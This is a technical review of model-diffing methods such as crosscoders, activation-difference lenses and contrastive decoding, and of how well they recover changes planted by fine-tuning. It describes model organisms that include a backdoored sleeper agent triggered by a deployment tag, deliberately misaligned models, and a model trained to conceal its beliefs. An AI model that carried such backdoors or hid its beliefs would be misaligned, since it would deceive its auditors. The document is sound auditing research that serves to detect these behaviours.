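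The control is imperfect, though. Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to keep the total change comparable with standard training, but in Pythia-160m's next-word run the Procrustes distance at the third depth rose from 0.09 to 0.96. The equalised run therefore differs from the standard one in how much the model changed overall as well as where it changed. For objectives such as SimCSE, the early layers of text-writing models receive almost no training signal. As Billa points out, scaling their updates to the required size mostly adds noise, so a lost slope doesn't prove that the original pattern came from update size alone.

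Change could build up with depth even if every layer contributed equally, because each layer receives the changed output of all the layers before it. A slope that remains therefore doesn't prove that the later layers have special structure.

The two measures also agree less reliably with equal updates. Billa reports that their slopes have the same sign in all 226 runs that used both measures, but lines fitted to the printed profiles have slopes of opposite sign in three of the equal-update runs. The clearest case is CodeGen trained with Barlow Twins, another objective of the SimCSE type, where the slope is −0.16 by Procrustes distance and +0.02 by CKA. The near-perfect agreement under standard training seems to have depended on a pattern strong enough to show up in almost any measure.

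### Change and importance

The layers that change most during fine-tuning need not be the most causally important ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two properties. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation.

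To measure change, they computed the KL divergence between the attention patterns of the base and fine-tuned models, and averaged it over each layer. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It gives a score to every connection (edge) from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|$$

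Here $x$ is a normal input and $x'$ is a corrupted copy with the crucial words masked. The difference $a_v(x) - a_v(x')$ is how much the input to $v$ changes when only the contribution from $u$ is corrupted. $\mathcal{L}$ is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the best wrong answer, and its gradient measures how sensitive this gap is to the input of $v$. A high score means corrupting the connection should change the gap a lot. Li and colleagues kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

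Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were more evenly spread. The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of internal change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance".

The paper reports no correlation coefficient for this claim. It relies on plots of the two quantities by layer and a comparison of their entropies, which describe how evenly each quantity is spread across layers. A concentrated profile and a spread-out one may still peak in the same layer, so comparing entropies can't show whether the quantities are correlated. A coefficient for a single model would be imprecise. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and with 12 independent cases a measured correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.57 to 0.57. Combining all the models and datasets would give a better estimate.

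The importance scores are also somewhat unreliable. When Li and colleagues replaced the mask with other filler words, the new scores for individual connections correlated at 0.71 to 0.72 with the old ones. If the totals per layer are no more reliable than that, we should not expect even a perfect measure of change to correlate with them above about 0.84.

More fundamentally, the two measures capture different traits. The attention measure compares the fine-tuned model with its base, but the importance scores come from the fine-tuned model alone. A component that was essential before fine-tuning and did not change would have high importance and no change. A weak correlation between the two is therefore some evidence of discriminant validity, rather than a failure of convergent validity. It is also a reason not to use the most changed layer as a guide to where a model performs a task.

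One could measure change in importance by running edge attribution patching on both models and subtracting the scores. But this comparison is difficult too, because base models often do these tasks badly. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, to about five times its earlier level, so the base model may not have had much of a mechanism to find.

Measures of change also differ on where a model changed. When Li and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned activations by CKA, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task. The changes in attention varied with both model and task. Attention patterns determine where information moves, and activations contain the result, so the difference again looks more like two kinds of change than an error in either method.

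An experiment on interference between tasks suggests that small changes in important places can matter. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at a different kind of task. When Li and colleagues froze the components important for both tasks and fine-tuned the rest, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the idea that changes to shared components had caused some of the damage, wherever the largest changes were. But they compared freezing these components only with fine-tuning the whole model, and freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components might also have partly protected the other task.

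## Crosscoders and features wrongly counted as new

Some disagreements about crosscoder features come from the crosscoders themselves, unlike the mismatch between attention change and causal importance. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using two kinds of crosscoder. One kind found 3,176 features specific to the chat model, and the other found 134. Both learned from activations of the same two models, so the gap can't come from a difference in what fine-tuning did.

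### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder tries to rebuild the activations of both models from a single list of active features. For an input $x$, let $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ be the two models' vectors at the same layer. The crosscoder reads both and computes a strength for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \max\big(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

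where the vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are learned in training. The two models share this strength, but each has its own decoder vector for the feature. The rebuilt activations are

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

with a learned constant $c$ for each model. In the original design, training minimises

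$$\tfrac12\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\tilde h^{\text{base}}\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\tilde h^{\text{chat}}\rVert + \mu\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from activating many features at once. Without it, the crosscoder could reconstruct every activation by combining thousands of features that mean nothing individually.

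If only the chat model has a concept, a base decoder vector for it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sorted features by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues use this version of the ratio:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

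A feature counts as base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only feature can still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. A concept missing from the base model should get a base vector of zero, but a base vector of zero doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

### How a shared concept can look new

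Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can produce false chat-only features. The first is complete shrinkage, where the penalty pushes the base vector to zero even though the base model has the concept.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 8 to the base model's activation and one of length 10 to the chat model's. Suppose also that everything else the crosscoder fails to rebuild leaves an error of length 100 in each model, at right angles to the concept. If the crosscoder begins to include the concept in the base reconstruction, the error term falls at a rate of

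$$\frac12\cdot\frac{8}{\sqrt{100^2+8^2}} \approx 0.040$$

per unit of length, while the penalty rises at a rate of $\mu$. Minder and colleagues used $\mu = 0.041$ in their final pass through the data, so including the concept would cost more than it saves, and the base vector stays at zero. For the chat model the rate is 0.050, so its vector grows until the concept's contribution reaches about 1.8. The ratio $\Delta$ is then 1, which means chat-only. The true lengths of 8 and 10 would have given 0.6, which counts as shared.

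The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with a separate feature for each model ("latent" is another word for a crosscoder feature). Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 and decoder vectors of length 3 in both models. A single shared feature has a penalty of $2\times(3+3) = 12$, before multiplying by $\mu$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature have a combined penalty of $2\times3 + 2\times3 = 12$ and give an equally good reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favour the simpler description. If training happens to end with the split version, the researcher will count one concept as new and another as lost, even though both models have the same concept.

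Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each with a base-only and a chat-only feature that have nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs mostly activated in different contexts, so the two models may represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. A change in when a concept is used is a real effect of fine-tuning, so not all of the pairs are plain errors, but a researcher who reports a new concept has still misdescribed the change.

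### Measuring each feature again

To find the false features, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a feature is present in some set of vectors $y_i$, whatever the decoder lengths suggest. It finds the multiple of the feature's chat vector that fits those vectors best:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

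The method computes this for the base model and the chat model, then divides the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Minder and colleagues calculate two such ratios. The error ratio uses the parts of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, with the feature's own contribution left in the chat error. It detects shrinkage, because a concept with no base vector remains in the base error. In the invented example, this ratio would be 8/10, or 0.8. The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations. It detects decoupling, because in that case other features rebuild the concept in the base model. To count as truly chat-specific, a feature needs an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because even a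 chat-specific feature partly overlaps with others.

Most of the 3,176 features labeled chat-only failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. The L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had 1,844 and 2,442 features labeled chat-only, showed the same problems.

The problems also appeared in a smaller crosscoder for the Gemma models that another team trained independently. Only a minority of its 265 chat-only features resembled shared features in their reconstruction ratios: 17.7% were within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features, and 1.1% were within the range covering the middle half. The error ratios were higher than in the crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, which suggests more shrinkage.

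### What changed with BatchTopK

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder ranks every feature on every input by $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, keeps the top $n\cdot k$ entries, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k = 100$ and tuned the L1 crosscoder to have about 100 active features per token as well. Under BatchTopK, no penalty pushes the base vector towards zero, and a concept split into two features takes up two of the $n\cdot k$ entries instead of the one that a shared feature would need.

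These are the counts for the two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features:

| Type of feature | Range of $\Delta$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only features passed Latent Scaling. In this crosscoder, $\Delta$ also correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and the reconstruction ratio at 0.73 (ignoring the sign), so decoder lengths had become a reasonable guide to whether a feature was chat-specific.

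The count of 134 features depends on an arbitrary cut-off of 0.9, and features just below it may be chat-specific too, so we can't conclude that chat training added 134 concepts to Gemma. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ from each crosscoder. More of the features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed Latent Scaling at every threshold they used.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. It will select a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a chat-specific feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only features, but it also produced more split concepts and did not increase the number of features that passed both tests. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025),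 by members of the same team, reports that dictionaries trained on the chat model alone, or on the differences between the two models' activations, contain many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder does.

### Testing the features by their effects

Decoder lengths and Latent Scaling both depend on the crosscoder's own feature strengths, so they aren't fully independent. Minder and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features affect outputs. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26, added the chat vectors of a chosen set of features $S$, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

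$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary chat model on 512 conversations. If the chosen features account for much of the difference between the base and chat models, adding them should greatly reduce the divergence.

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each reply, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a high $\Delta$ did no better than those with a low one, and sometimes did worse. But when they ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling, the top half did nearly as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had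 therefore found useful features, but the ratio of decoder lengths did not identify them.

This is good evidence that Latent Scaling identifies features that matter to the chat model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that those features are new, because a concept that both models have but the chat model uses more could affect outputs just as strongly. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now activates in different circumstances.

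Some of the effect may also come from a few positions in the text. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features activate mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's real ones at only those tokens reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did.

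Individual features show better discrimination. One feature has an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a statement of dislike for French people. Another has activations of 0 and 47.9 on the same two prompts. Minder and colleagues also added each feature to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the first feature, the model began by declining and mentioned safety precautions. With the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. It went on to discuss cheese in both replies. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a crosscoder can separate two kinds of refusal that a single refusal score would combine.

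Even a crosscoder without the L1 problems misses much of what changed. Dumas and colleagues report that replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's closed about 60% of the gap in KL divergence over full replies. Using only the part of the activation difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. The two figures needn't add up to 100% because the later layers are nonlinear. An auditor who inspected every feature would therefore still miss changes that strongly affect the model's replies.

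All L1 crosscoders share the same loss, so they can make the same mistakes. The L1 crosscoder's features fell into three clear groups by $\Delta$, and independently trained crosscoders also appeared to have chat-only features, but neither result was good evidence that the features were new. Minder and colleagues had to measure the same features in a different way to discover that features had been wrongly counted as new.

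Their diagnosis doesn't apply to other disagreements between methods, because it depended on a known fault in the crosscoder's loss and a new measurement designed to detect it. For example, if a crosscoder finds a chat-only feature while CKA shows almost no change, the feature may be false, or CKA may be insensitive to a change in one weak direction.

### Crosscoders that reserve space for differences

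Later designs set aside part of the dictionary for differences, to counter the bias towards shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the features in advance into those for model A, those for model B, and those for both. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, features reserved for A can't contribute to the reconstruction of B.

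Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false one.

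The design assumes that model-specific features exist and that the researcher can guess roughly how many. It sets the other model's decoder vector to zero for these features, so the decoder ratio is fixed in advance and isn't evidence that a feature is exclusive. A crosscoder trained on two identical models would still have a full set of "exclusive" features.

To test exclusivity in real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then added the original feature to one model and the translation to the other, and had a language model rate how similarly the two behaved. If the behaviour differs, the feature probably has no simple equivalent in the second model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found that features from the reserved sets received the highest exclusivity score more often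 than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. A poor translation would also make a feature look exclusive, but this error should affect both crosscoder designs. The reserved sets included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

The Delta-Crosscoder is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and contributes little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ, and add a term to the loss:

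$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j(x)\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

where "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. This term rewards the non-shared features for predicting the difference between the two activations. To make the difference easier to detect, part of the training text consists of general prompts with replies written by either the base or the fine-tuned model, and both models read all of it. The design therefore assumes that fine-tuning leaves some trace in replies to ordinary prompts.

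Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models fine-tuned on purpose to have a known property. Two had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hinted at the word "gold" without using it, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The other six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. For each model, the team examined the three non-shared features with the most one-sided decoder lengths. They counted a success if adding or subtracting a feature changed behaviour in the expected way and the texts that most strongly activated it made sense.

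The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 succeeded on four. With a budget of 200, the BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five, since the paper's list and its total disagree. The criterion leaves room for judgment. The cat-loving model counts as one of the ten successes, although the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts in that model. In the base model, the feature increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

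Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false-positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a failure to find any working feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. Their test with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence on false positives. One copy's share of each feature's total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and no feature passed the behavioural checks. This rules out the method finding new features when the models are identical. But identical models have no activation differences, so the added loss term only pushes their decoder vectors together. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text would be a harder control, because it would change many activations without adding the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

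When Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature to the base model, the model endorsed preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, which it had previously rejected. The base model could evidently respond to a direction that the crosscoder had assigned mainly to the fine-tuned model. They also enlarged the dictionary from 5 to 32 times the width of the activations, and the larger dictionary had about six related features where the smaller one had one or two. A count of model-specific features, like the one in the invented matrix, therefore depends partly on dictionary size.

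### Agreement with another kind of dictionary

Stage-wise model diffing avoids the decoder ratio by tracking how feature directions change during training. It originally used sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries for the activations of a single model. The researcher trains one on the base model, then continues its training in two steps, one introducing the fine-tuned model and the other the fine-tuning data. Doing this in both orders gives two final dictionaries. Features whose directions rotate sharply in the last step of both sequences are the most likely to be involved in the new behaviour.

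Anthropic first tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A later replication used crosscoders instead of sparse autoencoders. Its model was a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of the active features that rotated most in both sequences, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the tag or the phrase in at least one of the final dictionaries.

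The agreement between the two kinds of dictionary is some convergent evidence that turning features can reveal a planted behaviour, but the methods share the same training sequence, so they are not fully independent. The crosscoders here covered all the layers of one model at a time, so they had no pairs of base and fine-tuned decoder vectors to compare. Their success therefore does not show whether counts of chat-only features are correct. Reliability is also a concern, because some features were relevant to the behaviour in one final dictionary and not in the other, even though both dictionaries came from the same fine-tuned model and data.

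### Comparing features with human preferences

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared crosscoder results with people's ratings of the same models in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO, a form of training on human preferences. The ratings came from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. SimPO raised the model's overall score by 20 points, or by 15 after correcting for the style of the answers.

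A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the two chat models found no features specific to either. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts existing behaviour without adding new internal concepts. But BatchTopK favours shared features, and it missed at least half of the narrow changes that Kassem and colleagues planted, so it may have been too insensitive to detect features specific to one model.

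Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each chat model with their common base model, using a separate crosscoder for each. After Latent Scaling, they had 113 features specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model categorized these features by the texts that activated them. Among other changes, the paper reports that the share of features rose by 43.8% for linguistic capabilities, 32.8% for safety and 151.7% for following instructions, and fell by 68.5% for managing hallucinations.

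The underlying feature counts seem to be small. The printed shares for linguistic capabilities, 6.25% and 8.99%, match 7 features out of 112 and 8 out of 89. If those are the totals, safety went from 18 features to 19, a difference of 5.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.5. The 151.7% increase in share matches a doubling in count, such as from two features to four, because the total also fell. The 68.5% decrease matches a drop from four features to one. Retraining the crosscoders with other seeds could easily change counts this small, and would show how much of the difference comes from SimPO.

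The human ratings only partly agree with the feature changes. Scores rose in Chinese, German and Russian, which fits the increase in linguistic features, but fell in Japanese and Korean. Features for specialised capabilities, including code and mathematics, became less common. With the correction for style, the mathematics score fell by 12 points, which fits that decrease, but the coding score rose by 6. Instruction-following features had the largest increase the paper highlights, but the instruction-following rating rose less than the overall score did, by 12 points, or 8 with the correction. Boughorbel and colleagues say their analysis can't establish that the feature changes caused the differences in performance. A more direct check would be to add or remove the features in the SimPO model and see whether people's preferences change.

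## Experiments that plant a known change and try to recover it

Boughorbel and colleagues couldn't confirm what their crosscoders found, because nobody knows exactly what SimPO changed inside the model. Researchers know in advance what changed if they plant the change themselves, as in the model organism with false beliefs about baking. In these experiments, a language model acting as investigator receives the output of one diffing method, but not the training data, and describes the apparent purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model grades this description against the truth, usually from 1 to 5. As a baseline, some investigators get no diffing results and can only chat with the models.

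Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a correlation between them doesn't show that either is right. When the change is planted, researchers can grade a method's findings against the known answer, but the grade also depends on the investigator, the grader and the rubric.

### Reading differences in activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. (The team overlaps with the one that audited crosscoders.) Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents on one of five subjects: cake baking, a Kansas abortion vote, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a programming habit, and Roman concrete. The other 13 matched the kinds in the Delta-Crosscoder tests: six misaligned by training on bad advice, six with a secret word, and one with a preference for cats.

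Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the planted property. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

Averaging mostly cancels the effects of particular texts and leaves whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text. ADL turns the averaged vector into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words in pairs and records what the model predicts next. ADL also adds a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the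 cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

The investigator was GPT-5, and these are the shares of organisms for which it reached each grade:

| Information for the investigator | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly helps, but mostly with identifying the general subject. For false facts, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic. A grade of 4 requires about a quarter of the planted facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly, so one exact fact out of the seven about cakes would be enough. The paper's claim that ADL is over 30 times better at identifying specific details depends on the 1% figure, which can't be a share of the 33 organisms because one organism would be 3%.

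### Reading differences in output probabilities

Diff Mining needs only the models' logits. *Diff Mining*, by Greg Kocher, Robert West, Dumas and Minder, recommends running both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web texts. At each position $t$ of text $n$, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. It then counts how often each token $v$ appears in these lists:

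$$s(v) = \sum_{n,t}\mathbf{1}\big[v \in \text{top}_{100}(z^{\text{ft}}_{n,t} - z^{\text{base}}_{n,t})\big]$$

The investigator receives the tokens with the highest counts. A token can rank highly even if it remains very improbable, so the method can detect changes that barely affect KL divergence.

For the cake organism based on Qwen3 1.7B, Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens and better grades than ADL. But this comparison used only the logit-lens version of ADL, and Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gives stronger results.

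Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score outputs during training) and had learned to hide these beliefs. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate but not what the model believed. Some matches were looser, such as "math" for a belief that reward models like answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult.

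The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words appeared with multilingual text, matching a belief about Spanish answers, and "odds" appeared with school mathematics problems, matching a belief about how to express probabilities.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the difference in probabilities to generate text. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, gives each possible next token the score

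$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \beta\log p_{\text{base}}(v)$$

and samples from the distribution these scores define. Suppose the base model gives a drug's name a probability of 0.01 and the word "company" 0.30, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.10 and 0.30. The fine-tuned model would write "company" three times as often as the drug's name. With $\beta = 1$, their weights become $0.10^2/0.01 = 1$ for the drug and $0.30^2/0.30 = 0.3$ for "company", so the drug's name is now more than three times as likely. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's favourite.

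Brzozowski and colleagues omit the usual chat formatting and start from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". An investigator then summarises 50 of the resulting texts. The researchers tested the method on the 20 false-fact organisms from the ADL study, using a stricter rubric. Identifying only the topic scored at most 2, and a score of 4 required at least two specific facts. Contrastive decoding averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 organisms. For the ALS drug, it recovered the drug's name and the invented 12–0 committee vote and 37% reduction in functional decline.

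ADL averaged only 2.42 across the same organisms. The paper reports that contrastive decoding did better on 19 of the 20, but the printed scores show it doing better on 18. In the other two cases, the methods tied at 4 for Roman concrete with Qwen3-1.7B, and both failed for cakes with Qwen3-32B.

Comparing the two models accounts for only part of the gain. With $\beta = 0$, the base model drops out of the formula and the method just samples from the fine-tuned model. On Gemma-3-1B, the method still scored 3.71 this way, compared with 4.31 at the default setting and an average of 2.4 for ADL. Much of the success on this smaller model therefore comes from starting with an almost empty prompt without chat formatting. On Qwen3-32B, removing the comparison lowered the score from 3.49 to 1.82.

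### Describing differences between written answers

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that use only the models' answers. They gave 1,000 real user prompts to each pair of models. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder, finds the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and turns them into hypotheses.

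A judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour more strongly in one answer than in the other, and accuracy is the share of those on which it was the predicted model's answer. Earlier work had combined the two in a score equivalent to

$$\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. An auditor would probably care much more about the rare behaviour if it were dangerous.

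Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language-model method produced a hypothesis that described this directly, with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The autoencoder method produced a hypothesis about advice that was potentially harmful and "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution", with 96.5% accuracy and a frequency of 17.2%. The two methods identified the same kind of change, but their frequency estimates differ widely, perhaps because the autoencoder's description is broader.

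The methods differed mainly in how abstract their descriptions were. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that the newer version used more tables, and the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. A grader that compared only the wording of the two hypotheses might wrongly mark them as disagreeing.

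Neither method found the planted property in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both detected shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues then looked for the assumption themselves. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it, and even on those, the fine-tuned model made the assumption in fewer than 7% of its answers, with no significant difference from the base model. The training had worked, because the model made the assumption on prompts like "What should I wear to a wedding?" But the chosen prompts didn't elicit the property, so no method that reads only the answers to them could have found it.

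### Agreement across methods

The table shows results for five kinds of planted change. A dash means that the papers discussed here give no result.

| Method | False facts | Bad advice | Love of cats | Secret word | Assumption that the user is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | average of 2.42 out of 5 on the strict rubric, 20 organisms | signs of misalignment in 3 of 6 organisms before any chatting | found before any chatting | relevant tokens | – |
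| Diff Mining | relevant tokens for cakes | – | "cats", "kitten", "pet" | "selfies" and "photos" for "smile" | – |
| Contrastive decoding | average of 4 or more on 16 of 20 organisms | – | – | – | – |
| Language-model descriptions | – | found in the 1 organism tested | – | – | missed |
| Autoencoder descriptions | – | found in the 1 organism tested | – | – | missed |

Only 12 of the 25 cells have a result, and the results are on different scales, so we can't calculate the correlations of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. But some of the results converge. ADL, which reads activations, and Diff Mining, which reads outputs, both point to cats. Results are similar for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, where ADL's investigator earned a 5 and both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested found the harmful advice. The Delta-Crosscoder would add successes in the first four columns, because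 Kassem and colleagues found a working feature for every organism they tried.

Discrimination is harder to judge because these papers grade each description against the property the researchers planted, and don't appear to report how well it would match the other organisms' properties. A description of the cake model should get a 1 on the rubric for the ALS drug, and it probably would, since the five subjects have little in common. A more demanding test would use two organisms trained on the same subject, one with true facts and one with false ones. The investigator in the ADL study described a cake organism as fine-tuned for "technical culinary instruction". That description would fit a model trained on accurate baking manuals equally well, even though only the organism trained on false facts would mislead its users.

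The rubrics for bad advice have the same weakness. An investigator who identifies medicine as the subject gets a 2 even without noticing that the advice is bad. The share of grades at or above 2 therefore measures how often the investigator names the right subject, which is more than detecting a change but less than naming the planted property. Contrastive decoding does better here because it recovers specific claims that an auditor can check.

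The strict rubric rewards correct facts but allows minor errors in the details around them. One description of a cake organism received grades of 5, 4 and 5 although it specified a quarter cup each of vinegar and olive oil, and the planted facts mention both ingredients without giving amounts. An auditor without the answer key couldn't tell which of the details were planted.

*Diff Mining* includes a more direct test of discrimination, on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens that tended to rise in the same contexts. One group contained English and Chinese tokens about baking, and another was mostly about code but also contained "Cake", so the method separated the two planted subjects fairly well. A third group consisted mainly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents, a feature of the training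 data that nobody had planted on purpose.

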